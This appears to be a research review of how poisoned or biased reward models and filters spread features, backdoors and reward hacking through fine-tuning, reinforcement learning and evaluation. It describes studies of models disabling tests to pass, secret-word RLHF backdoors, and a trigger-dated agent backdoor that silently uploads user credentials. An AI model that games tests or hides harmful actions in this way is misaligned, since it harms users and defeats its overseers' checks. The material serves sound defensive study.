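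Baumgärtner and colleagues also had an unpoisoned reward model rank answers from the poisoned policies at each stage. After the initial fine-tuning and after round 1, it seldom ranked an answer with a planted mention first, although such answers were available and the poisoned reward model chose them. It began to pick them only once most of the candidates contained a mention. This suggests that a clean filter would have limited the mentions early on. The team did not fine-tune on the clean model's choices, so the test can't show whether a clean filter would have reversed the poisoning over several rounds. They recommend taking the fine-tuning data and the reward model's training data from different sources.

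### Features that are already common

An attacker doesn't need to poison the fine-tuning data if the feature they want is already common, as bold text and lists are in chatbot answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, began with about 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed every answer containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the other was the same text without it.

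Adding only about 100 pairs with lists, equal to 0.14% of the dataset, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, where 50% would be neutral. Adding about 500 pairs, or 0.7%, raised it to 77.5%. The same amount of bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

Best-of-N selection exploited the reward model's bias toward bold text and lists. Going from one candidate to 256 raised the share of selected answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares stayed well below the formula's limit, which is essentially 100%. For many prompts, probably either nearly every candidate contains a list or none does, which leaves the reward model little to choose between.

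Repeated training had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The policy generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward model's ranking determined the preference pair. This filter keeps both the preferred and rejected answers, so the policy also learns what to avoid.

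| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| One pass over all the prompts | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Three passes, each on a third of the prompts, with new answers each time | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Both trained policies had the same number of scored answers, but in the three-pass version each pass sampled from a policy that the previous pass had shifted. Bold text therefore appeared more and more often in the samples, where the reward model could favor it. This is the same compounding as in the small model, and it started from a rate below half a percent.

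The claim that less than 1% of biased data is enough needs two qualifications. First, the reward model in these DPO runs had learned from 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, over 2% in total. Second, Zhang and colleagues list for comparison an outside model trained by the same iterative method, but with a reward model they had not tampered with. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of their own models. The planted pairs clearly changed the reward model, but the later rise in bold text can't all be attributed to them, since popular reward models often score bold text higher anyway.

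### When the filter is clean

A filter can also spread a feature it doesn't reward, if that feature accompanies something it does reward. Africa and Mani (2026) prove in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that if a bad trait is more common among higher-scoring answers, picking the top answer makes the trait more frequent, and sampling more candidates never weakens the effect. Selection reduces the trait if it is less common among those answers. The proof doesn't depend on why score and trait are correlated.

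Hahm and colleagues tested this with four public reward models. Given two similar answers, all four tended to prefer the one without the word "AI". The team then used them to select among answers from a policy whose answers with "AI" were also better, and the word became more frequent as the number of candidates grew. With a second policy, whose answers with "AI" were only slightly better, reward models trained on that policy's own comparisons raised the share of selected answers containing the word from 11.0% with one candidate to 33.2% with 16. The share did not rise when the word was unrelated to quality.

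An attacker could make a brand name overrepresented in filtered data by making the policy's answers better whenever they mention the brand. An overrepresented brand name is therefore not enough to show that the reward model has a planted bias.

Africa and Mani also found that selection may not be what changes the policy. They took models trained to misbehave in one of four ways and fine-tuned them on their own answers, chosen or rewritten by various methods. This generally reduced cheating on tasks and increased sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Rejection sampling with an outside reward model produced the same pattern. But in most cases, high-scoring and low-scoring answers were about equally likely to show the bad trait, so by Africa and Mani's own proof, selection should have had little effect.

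They therefore fine-tuned some of the models on one answer per prompt, with no selection. Cheating still fell by 7.1 percentage points. Sycophancy barely changed without selection, but rose by 4.2 points when the method chose the answer the model was most confident in. Much of the change in cheating evidently came from fine-tuning a model on its own output, while the rise in sycophancy came from choosing among outputs. None of the experiments on poisoned filters described above included this control, so some of the change attributed to the reward model could have come from the fine-tuning.

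### Cheats that pass the test

A filter can do damage even if it doesn't multiply bad examples, because a later stage of training can use the few it lets through. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the problem or the test. The team could always tell which it had done, because the arithmetic is easy to check.

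Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the kept solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats. The filter was a program rather than a learned reward model. It kept almost everything, so it can't have changed the proportion of cheats much. It failed by giving cheats and correct solutions the same score.

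Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on the kept solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the same test. After fine-tuning alone, the models almost never cheated, but many started to within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in over 96% of cases. When the team applied reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and those two did not include either of these Qwen models.

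The result varied considerably between models. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. That resistance depended partly on the proportion of cheats in the data. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smaller models, reached about 80% when the team raised that proportion to between 5% and 20% in a set of 2,000 examples.

The strongest evidence that the leaked examples caused the cheating comes from removing them. When the team deleted them before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, its best result under any condition. The examples also seem to have taught a particular method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by disabling the test, while a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target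 number instead.

With a shared reward model, a low rate of the feature after filtering is weak evidence that the feature will stay rare. A check of the fine-tuned models would have found almost no cheating shortly before cheating became dominant.

Fine-tuning data can also preserve a bias after the developer has corrected the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unplanned case. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions also rose in samples without the personality prompt. OpenAI says one way such a habit can spread is through reusing model outputs as fine-tuning data, but does not report whether the same reward had selected those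 outputs.

OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Employees noticed the creature words as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress them.

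## The reward model as training signal

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's score in every update, often for hundreds or thousands of updates. A bonus planted in the reward model therefore keeps pushing the policy throughout training. In theory, the strength of the KL penalty determines how far the bonus can move the policy, and this limit can be calculated exactly.

### The exact optimum

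The opening section gave the optimum without a proof. To derive it for a single prompt, define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r(y) = β · log[ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β · log Z. Putting this into the training objective turns it into

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

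The term β · log Z is the same for every policy π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007, whose results language model researchers largely rediscovered.

In the small model, quality is independent of the planted feature, so it cancels out of a comparison between answers with the feature and answers without it. What remains is

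new odds of the feature = old odds · e^(b/β).

With b = 1 and β = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, and the share of answers with the feature rises from 5% to 28%. Average quality also rises from 0 to 2, a large and real improvement. The average score rises from 0.05 to 2.28, and only about a tenth of that gain comes from the bonus, so the run would look healthy to a developer watching the reward curve.

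A β of 0.5 is a strong penalty. With the β of 0.01 that Meta used for its smaller chatbots, and on the small model's scale of scores, a bonus of 0.05 would raise the feature's frequency from 5% to 89%. That bonus would reverse the order of only about one in 750 random pairs of the untrained policy's answers, so no accuracy test would detect it.

If answers with the feature are worse by c points on average, b − c replaces b in the formula, so the feature won't spread unless b is greater than c. For example, forcing a company's name into unrelated answers may lower their score by more than the bonus raises it, and then training makes the name rarer.

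### Moving the reference point

Some developers periodically replace the KL penalty's reference, the frozen starting model, with the current policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that with a fixed reference, a strong penalty limits how much the policy can improve, while a weak one lets it lose the variety of good answers it began with. Resetting the reference lets the policy keep improving, in principle all the way to the highest reward, while keeping that variety.

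For a planted feature, each reset starts the multiplication again from a higher base. With β = 0.5, b = 1 and full convergence in every round, the small model gives:

| | Answers with the feature | Average quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| After one round | 28.0% | 2 | 2.28 |
| After two rounds | 74.2% | 4 | 4.74 |
| After three rounds | 95.5% | 6 | 6.96 |

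*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the general rule that after i converged rounds, the optimum is the same as for a single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. Three rounds at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one round at about 0.17. In its experiments, resets gave better results than lowering β on the same schedule. One experiment trained a small model to summarize text for 1,500 steps, and its usual setting was a reset every 200 steps, or seven in all. Two resets were enough to take the feature past 95% in the small model.

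A pipeline can reset its reference policy even if no one calls it a reset. This happens when each new stage of reinforcement learning starts from the last stage's policy and measures the penalty against that policy.

### Why real training falls short of the formula

The last row of the table is unrealistic because only about one in a billion of the untrained policy's answers has a quality of 6, and no training run samples enough answers to find them. Real policies learn only from the answers they sample, which also limits how a planted feature spreads. GRPO compares answers within a group, so the bonus matters only in groups where some answers have the feature and others don't. With groups of eight, that is 34% of groups when the feature appears in 5% of answers, but fewer than 1% when it appears in one answer per thousand. The share of mixed groups grows as the feature spreads, then shrinks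 once nearly every answer has it. The feature should therefore spread slowly at first, then rise suddenly and level off.

The starting rate can also affect where training ends up. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studied GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and showed that the probability of earning the reward follows a recursion that includes the reference policy's probability at every step.

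GRPO has a different optimum from the exponential one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, attribute this to GRPO dividing scores by the group's standard deviation and to its penalty term, which affects the policy differently from the KL divergence it is supposed to estimate. Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bias the same effect as a large one. If one of eight equally good answers has the planted feature, it scores 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average whether its bonus is 1 point or 0.001.

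Vojnovic and Yun analyze GRPO with two possible answers, groups of two and a reward model that always ranks one answer higher. They find that the higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β, however narrow its lead. With β at 0.04, which they report as the default in a popular Hugging Face training library, that is at least 96%. Under the exponential formula with the same β, a lead of 0.01 would raise an answer's probability from 5% to only 6.3%. A tiny bonus seldom decides the order of real answers, because they usually differ in quality by more than that, but when it decides between nearly tied answers, GRPO favors the winner as strongly as if its lead were large.

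Clipping, which limits how much each PPO or GRPO update can change the policy, mostly affects how quickly the policy changes. If an update can raise a word's probability by at most 20% of its current value, a word with a probability of 5% needs about ten updates to reach 28%, and training runs are much longer than that. Stopping early restrains the policy more. The formula describes a policy that further training would not improve, while developers stop after a fixed number of steps or when the scores look good enough.

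### Poisoned comparisons followed by PPO

Rando and Tramèr found that their secret word's effect was much harder to get into the policy than into the reward model. With 212 poisoned pairs, 0.5% of the data, the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the word fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. With 5% of the data poisoned, it fell to 28.2%, so the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in most pairs.

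They then ran PPO on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To test the resulting policies, they generated answers to 224 prompts, each with and without the secret word, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model. They removed the word from the prompts before scoring, so any difference in score came from the answers. Both models reliably gave harmful answers to prompts with the word only when at least 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100 pairs, were poisoned. On prompts without the word, the average score stayed the same at every poisoning rate.

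A poisoning rate of 3% was enough to produce a weaker version of the backdoor when PPO ran for two passes over the prompts instead of one. The same rate was also enough when the poison was restricted to one topic, murder, but the resulting backdoor worked well only on that topic and poorly on others.

Adding poisoned pairs makes the reward model more confident in its wrong scores and puts more prompts with the secret word into PPO. Two passes at 3% showed the policy more of those prompts than one pass at 5% did, but had a weaker effect. The reward model's confidence (b in the formula) therefore seems to matter more than the number of prompts.

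The unchanged scores on ordinary prompts don't establish that the model's answers are useful. At a poisoning rate of 10%, several of the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr print for harmful prompts without the secret word contain only an ellipsis, which a reward model trained to detect harm would not be expected to penalize. Rando and Tramèr warn that their training was brittle and sometimes produced useless text.

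A newer experiment casts doubt on the 5% figure. Sanderson and colleagues tried a similar attack on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and read the answers themselves to judge whether they were harmful. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had a meaningful effect only when the initial fine-tuning data was also poisoned. Rando and Tramèr had also fine-tuned their policies on poisoned data before PPO. They say they did this for simplicity and that the attack works without it, but it may have helped more than they thought. The two experiments used different models and measurements, so they don't settle the question.

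The attack on answer length in *RLHFPoison* needed no trigger. The team flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of safety comparisons, choosing pairs where the flip would do little harm to the safety ranking. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and used it to run PPO on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Measure | Clean labels | 5% flipped at random among pairs favoring short answers | 5% chosen by *RankPoison* |
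|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Policy's answer longer than the clean policy's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Average score from a clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |
| Answers that a separate classifier calls harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The top row shows that a direct test of the reward model can be misleading. The poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in almost exactly half of the test pairs, so someone checking for a length bias would have called it neutral, yet answers grew by 36%. The unpoisoned model had favored short answers because they were often safer, and the attack removed that preference.

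The two outside measures of quality also gave conflicting results. The clean reward model scored the *RankPoison* policy above the unpoisoned one, but the classifier flagged more of the poisoned policy's answers as harmful. If a developer had used only one measure, their choice would have determined whether they thought the attack did any damage beyond making answers longer.

The effect was larger when the team flipped labels to favor exclamation marks. The policy then used them 76.3% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the unpoisoned policy. Another variation used "How" at the start of a question as a trigger for longer answers. It lengthened the answers to 70.2% of those questions, but also to 54.4% of the others. Longer PPO training made the policy more vulnerable. As a defense, the team removed the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fit worst. This only reduced the share of longer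 answers to 65.3%, and harmful answers rose to 12.0%.

Hahm and colleagues directly compare filtering with reinforcement learning, in a setting with no outside attacker. Their reward model scored answers containing the word "AI" higher in 76.9% of closely matched pairs, by an average of 0.61 points. Best-of-16 selection with this reward model raised the word's frequency from 20% to 60%, while PPO raised it from 19.4% to 100%. Some of the increase came from rewarding quality, since the word accompanied better answers, and the policy's win rate against its starting version also rose.

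### A known bias under GRPO

In all of these attacks, the reward model's other flaws are mixed in with the planted one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by adding a bias of known size to an LLM judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges, both running on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. One grades each answer against a rubric. The other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is

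reward = rubric score + 0.5 · f,

with f equal to 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. This is the same form as the small model's score, with an LLM judge's rubric score in place of true quality. Because the team recorded the rubric score separately, they could see at every step how much of the reward came from the bonus.

One study trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. On each dataset, it tested four features in separate runs: particular words, a particular layout, kindly closing phrases, and praise for the answer itself. It dated the start of hacking to the step where the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Because any threshold for these conditions is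 arbitrary, the study tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of hacking | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 301–443 |
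| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct, closing phrases | Not reported | None | – |
| HealthBench, layout | Not reported | None | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in answers that do the task well with how often it appears in those that don't. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Features that rarely accompanied good answers took much longer to start spreading. This agrees with the small model, where a feature that lowers quality has a smaller net bonus. The rank correlation between odds ratio and starting step is −0.83, but with only six runs, one different result could change it substantially.

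Wang and colleagues suggest that the two runs without hacking avoided it because the policy wrote the rewarded features too rarely during exploration to discover the bonus. They suggest that kindly closing phrases are rare in answers to VerInstruct's instructions, as is the rigid layout in medical advice. They think longer training might have led to hacking in these runs, but they did not test this.

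The difficulty of producing a feature also matters after the model discovers it. When simply asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, phrases and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the layout. In the run with the layout bonus, the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. In the run that rewarded words on HealthBench, the words took 18 steps to go from 20% to 60%.

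The size of the bonus mattered less than the exponential formula might suggest. When it was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, hacking started at step 70 instead of step 133 for words on HealthBench, and at step 262 instead of step 316 for the layout on VerInstruct. After that, the layout took about 140 steps to spread at every bonus size. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which prevents a larger bonus from producing proportionally larger updates.

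Hacking reduced what the policies gained from training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The models trained with a bonus for words or closing phrases improved only slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, and the model rewarded for self-praise dropped to 36.1. After training on VerInstruct, all three hacked models scored lower than the untrained one on a separate test of following instructions.

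The rubric score that Wang and colleagues call a clean reference is free only of the bonus they added, since any flaw the Qwen judge already had would affect both curves. They compared the judge's scores with their own ratings at 24 points in training and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is small compared with the bonus of 0.5, but a weaker bias could go undetected.

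### Finding the bias in the training logs

Outside such an experiment, a developer has only the combined score. Wang and colleagues therefore built an LLM agent that looks for hacking using the rubric and ordinary training logs, which contain the step, prompt, answer and score. The agent cannot see the separate rubric score or which feature was planted. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that the policy might be exploiting, counts how often the shortcut appears at various steps, and narrows down when it became much more frequent.

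The best version found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it was 82 steps late on the gradual layout run. Even that estimate fell within the range of starting points given by different thresholds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also detected hacking in every run with four underlying models, but estimated its start less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which read a few answers at fixed points in training, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing one of them the scores did not help. Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector has to compare answers over time, because a single answer with a kindly closing phrase looks normal.

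The agent cost about five cents per run and doesn't need a second source of scores, which makes it an attractive check for a shared reward model. But the evaluation covered only the six runs where hacking had occurred. Wang and colleagues report no results for the two runs without hacking, which would have been an obvious test for false alarms. The agent also sometimes gave the wrong explanation at roughly the right time. For example, it described the kindly closing phrases as padding with comments about the answer. A developer acting on that description might remove the padding and leave the bias in place.

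### A preference that leaves no trace in the answers

The agent that reads the logs, like a person counting brand names, can find a feature only if it is visible. But Kim and Choi (2026) show in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge can pass on a preference through its scores even when the answers contain nothing related to it.

Kim and Choi trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed or fine-tuned to favor one animal. Rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. The reward was the judge's log-likelihood for the list, a measure of how probable the text was under the judge, and training used GRPO with a KL penalty for 80 steps. Each run was paired with another that started from the same weights but used a judge that favored a different animal. Kim and Choi then compared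 how strongly the two policies favored one animal's name over the other's when answering questions about preferences.

Kim and Choi tested every combination of the two models, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which gave 48 settings. They excluded two because the untrained model rarely wrote valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the policy's preference moved toward its judge's at a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be false. One more setting narrowly missed this threshold. In six of the 17, the lists contained only numbers.

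The effects were small. In the 17 settings, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by 2% to 18% between the two policies. Kim and Choi also sampled answers in 12 settings. The chosen animal shifted in two of them, and neither shift was convincing after correcting for the number of tests.

A judge that favored an animal gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or to numbers of a certain size. Most of the judge's score had nothing to do with the animal, but the small part that did consistently pushed the policy in one direction. In two settings, Kim and Choi checked that this was the cause by training policies on the average of the two judges' scores. The policies changed as much as before, but the animal preference no longer transferred. Replacing the scores with ranks within each group made no detectable difference, so the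 order of the answers was enough to carry the preference. The KL penalty gave little protection because the preference could transfer without moving the policy very far.

Further runs of the experiment used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The policy's description of its own manner moved at some point in training in seven of twelve settings. By the end, it had moved toward the judge's preference in four settings and away from it in two. The largest change in what the policies would say about themselves was about one percentage point.

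No transfer was detectable in any single setting when the judge came from the other model family. Kim and Choi also tried 8-billion-parameter judges in 16 combinations, including judges from the policy's own family, and found no detectable transfer in any single combination. These judges also favored certain lists because of their animal, but not the lists that would have shifted this policy. The risk therefore seems greatest when a policy learns from a judge with nearly identical weights, as when a developer lets a model grade its own answers.

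It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary reward models. A log-likelihood is a very detailed score that depends on every letter of the text. An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10 gives many answers the same grade, which would erase much of the ordering that transmitted the preference here. Kim and Choi did not test a trained reward model, which falls somewhere in between because its scores are finely graded but learned from comparisons of whole answers.

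## The reward model as evaluation metric

After training, a developer has to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. The quickest way is to average the reward model's scores over a set of test answers. If the reward model has a planted bias toward a feature, this average rises when the answers improve, but also when the feature becomes more common.

### What the average score measures

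In the small model, an answer's score is r = q + b·f. Over many answers, the average of f is the share of answers with the feature, so for any two policies

measured gain = gain in quality + b · (rise in the feature's share).

An unbiased judge would measure only the gain in quality. The extra term can decide which version of a policy a developer keeps. Suppose a training run has produced two checkpoints, or saved versions of the policy, and b is again 1:

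| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Answers with the feature | 5% | 60% |
| Average score from the shared reward model | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The shared reward model scores B 0.35 points higher than A. B's answers are worse by 0.20, but the feature's share is 55 percentage points higher, which adds 0.55 when the bonus b is 1. An unbiased judge would pick A. Any b above about 0.36 is enough to reverse that choice.

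Reporting a win rate instead of an average doesn't help. If quality varies within each checkpoint as it does in the untrained policy, the shared reward model scores B's answer above A's in 59% of random pairs, while an unbiased judge does so in 44%. A 59% win rate looks like a modest, believable improvement. The developer also can't find the bias by studying the scores more closely, because an average of 0.90 could just as well come from a policy with a quality of 0.90 and without the feature.

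Choosing a checkpoint this way is another round of best-of-N selection, with whole policies in place of single answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for selection on a score that equals the true value plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves, the expected share of the measured gain that is real is

variance of the true value / (variance of the true value + variance of the error).

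If average quality across ten checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.1, and feature share varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then with b = 1 the two contribute equal variance to the scores. On average, only half of the top checkpoint's lead then comes from better quality. The proportion can be much lower late in a run. If quality has leveled off while the feature is still spreading, the ranking of the last few checkpoints depends almost entirely on how often they show the feature.

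The same applies when a developer compares training methods. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used one reward model both to label preference pairs and to score the trained policies. The team tested three ways of dividing a labeling budget over three rounds of DPO. They also used GPT-4 as a judge to check for reward hacking, which they defined as improving according to the reward model while getting worse according to GPT-4. According to the reward model, dividing the budget equally was best, with a win rate of 19.57% against a fixed set of answers, compared with 19.41% for spending more of it early. According to GPT-4, spending more early was better than dividing it equally, at 13.49% compared with 13.11%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, so they don't show which judge was right.

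### New samples, new prompts and new judges

A developer who doubts a score can sample more answers, test on new prompts or use another judge. These correct different errors, but people often treat one as a substitute for another.

Scoring more answers reduces sampling error. With 100 answers from each checkpoint, B's lead of 0.35 is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance could occasionally produce. With 1,000 answers from each, the same lead is more than seven standard errors, so the developer becomes almost certain that B is better, even though B is the wrong choice.

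New prompts test generalization, but the judge scoring them can also fail to generalize. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its instructions on 15 cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 cases, agreement fell to 51.9%. If the suite included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. The new cases exposed the problem only because they came with human labels, which served as a second judge.

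Evaluating on new prompts does not remove a reward model's bias from the scores if the bias applies to every prompt. If the policy has learned to add a feature the reward model favors to all its answers, the feature will be just as common in its answers to new prompts, and the reward model will give them the same bonus.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used separate questions for training, validation and testing, but the same judge for all three. They had a language model write about 100,000 questions from scientific documents, each with a rubric, and set aside 15% for validation and another 15% for the final test. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, received the rubric and the source passage, while the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, received only the question. They used the judge's scores as the training reward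 and, on the validation questions, to choose a checkpoint. On the test questions, the policy's score from this judge rose from 26.1% before training to 71.7% after it.

The score on held-out questions is good evidence that the policy did more than memorize answers, but it can't show whether the policy learned to write better answers or answers that suit this judge. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the score "does not by itself rule out judge-specific reward hacking", and they had not yet compared the judge with people or with other judges.

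Four benchmarks that compare final answers with a key, and so need no judge, provide some outside evidence of improvement. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, both sets of math problems. On two versions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it rose from 25.2% to 33.9% and from 24.2% to 32.3%. So at least part of the improvement is probably real. But GPQA questions have four options, so the original model did no better than guessing, and some of the GPQA gain could have come from handling the format better. The results also come from a single training run, and they don't show how much of the 45.6-point gain on the judge's scale reflects better answers.

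Only a judge without the bias changes the b in the formula. Such a judge can also be a person who reads the answers and notices the feature. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a useful method in which the judge, a large Qwen model kept out of training, labels each answer as hacked or not. One measure it reports is the share of hacked answers among those that the training reward scored above the earlier policy's answers. The higher-scored answers produced the apparent improvement, so the effect of a planted bias should be concentrated in them.

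Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is biased, as when judges reached different verdicts comparing Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. A second judge may also share the first one's bias if the two have training data or ancestry in common.

### Test prompts without the trigger

Evaluation misses a bias that appears only with a trigger because ordinary test prompts don't contain the trigger. Replacing the shared reward model with an unbiased judge would not help, since both would score the policy's normal answers about the same. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a random test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and a single bad answer would barely change the average score.

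In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how well such behavior can be hidden. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as software agents that run commands. A system date in 2026 triggered the agent to run a command that uploaded the user's credentials, in addition to doing what the user had asked. The poisoned agents uploaded credentials on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of requests without it. At standard settings, their replies never mentioned the upload.

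The team then ran 18 standard benchmarks. On average, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The smaller poisoned models lost about six points, but a drop after fine-tuning can have many causes besides poisoning. For example, the larger poisoned models did worse on a test of tool use, but so did a model fine-tuned only on the clean conversations. Four benchmarks of safety and factuality did not separate poisoned from clean models either, and the poisoned models scored higher on one of them. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks measure average behavior and will miss behavior that appears only under a particular condition.

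The researchers planted the behavior through fine-tuning rather than a reward model, so their results concern evaluation and don't show how a poisoned reward would spread the behavior. They also found checks that worked without the trigger or without any quality score. At a very high sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, the poisoned models produced the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the clean model never did in 12,000 trials. A monitor that inspected commands before they ran caught every malicious one and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. Both tests involved a single, known command, so they don't show how well either check would find an unfamiliar one.

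### Metric interference in machine translation

The most detailed evidence on reusing a scorer comes from machine translation, where researchers have long used automatic metrics to evaluate systems and now also use them to build systems. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) define metric interference as using the same or related metrics for both purposes. They studied it in two settings, filtering training data and picking a system's outputs at test time.

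To study filtering, Pombal and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy learned from a random sample, and the others from the examples that scored best on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, three neural networks that estimate translation quality. The selected examples differed greatly between the three metrics. The researchers then scored each model's English-to-Chinese translations on nine metrics. Higher scores are better on all of them except MetricX, which measures errors.

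| Scored by | Random sample | CometKiwi filter | xCOMET filter | MetricX filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 24.36 | **26.57** | 26.13 | 24.04 |
| BLEU | 21.70 | **26.16** | 24.16 | 23.07 |
| COMET | 76.78 | **79.28** | 77.51 | 78.74 |
| BLEURT | 59.71 | **62.73** | 59.05 | 61.87 |
| CometKiwi | 67.79 | **72.99** | 68.54 | 72.08 |
| xCOMET, with a reference translation | 70.19 | 74.35 | **75.27** | 74.85 |
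| xCOMET, without one | 69.47 | 73.23 | **74.75** | 73.81 |
| MetricX, with a reference translation | 3.78 | 2.86 | 2.97 | **2.66** |
| MetricX, without one | 3.93 | 2.59 | 3.30 | **2.44** |

On each filtering metric, the best-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that metric. A team that used only one metric would have concluded that its filter was the best.

Yet the improvement over random data was mostly real. Of the 27 scores for filtered data, 25 were better than those for the random sample. The exceptions were BLEURT's score for the xCOMET filter and chrF's score for the MetricX filter. Filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on all nine metrics, including BLEU and chrF, which count words or characters shared with a human translation and have little in common with a neural network. This is evidence against the idea that a metric's scores are worthless when the same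 metric selected the data. It is also consistent with the arithmetic for a single round of filtering, where most of the measured gain was real. The interference mainly made it hard to tell which filter was best. The four metrics not used for filtering all ranked CometKiwi first, but one of them, COMET, is closely related to it.

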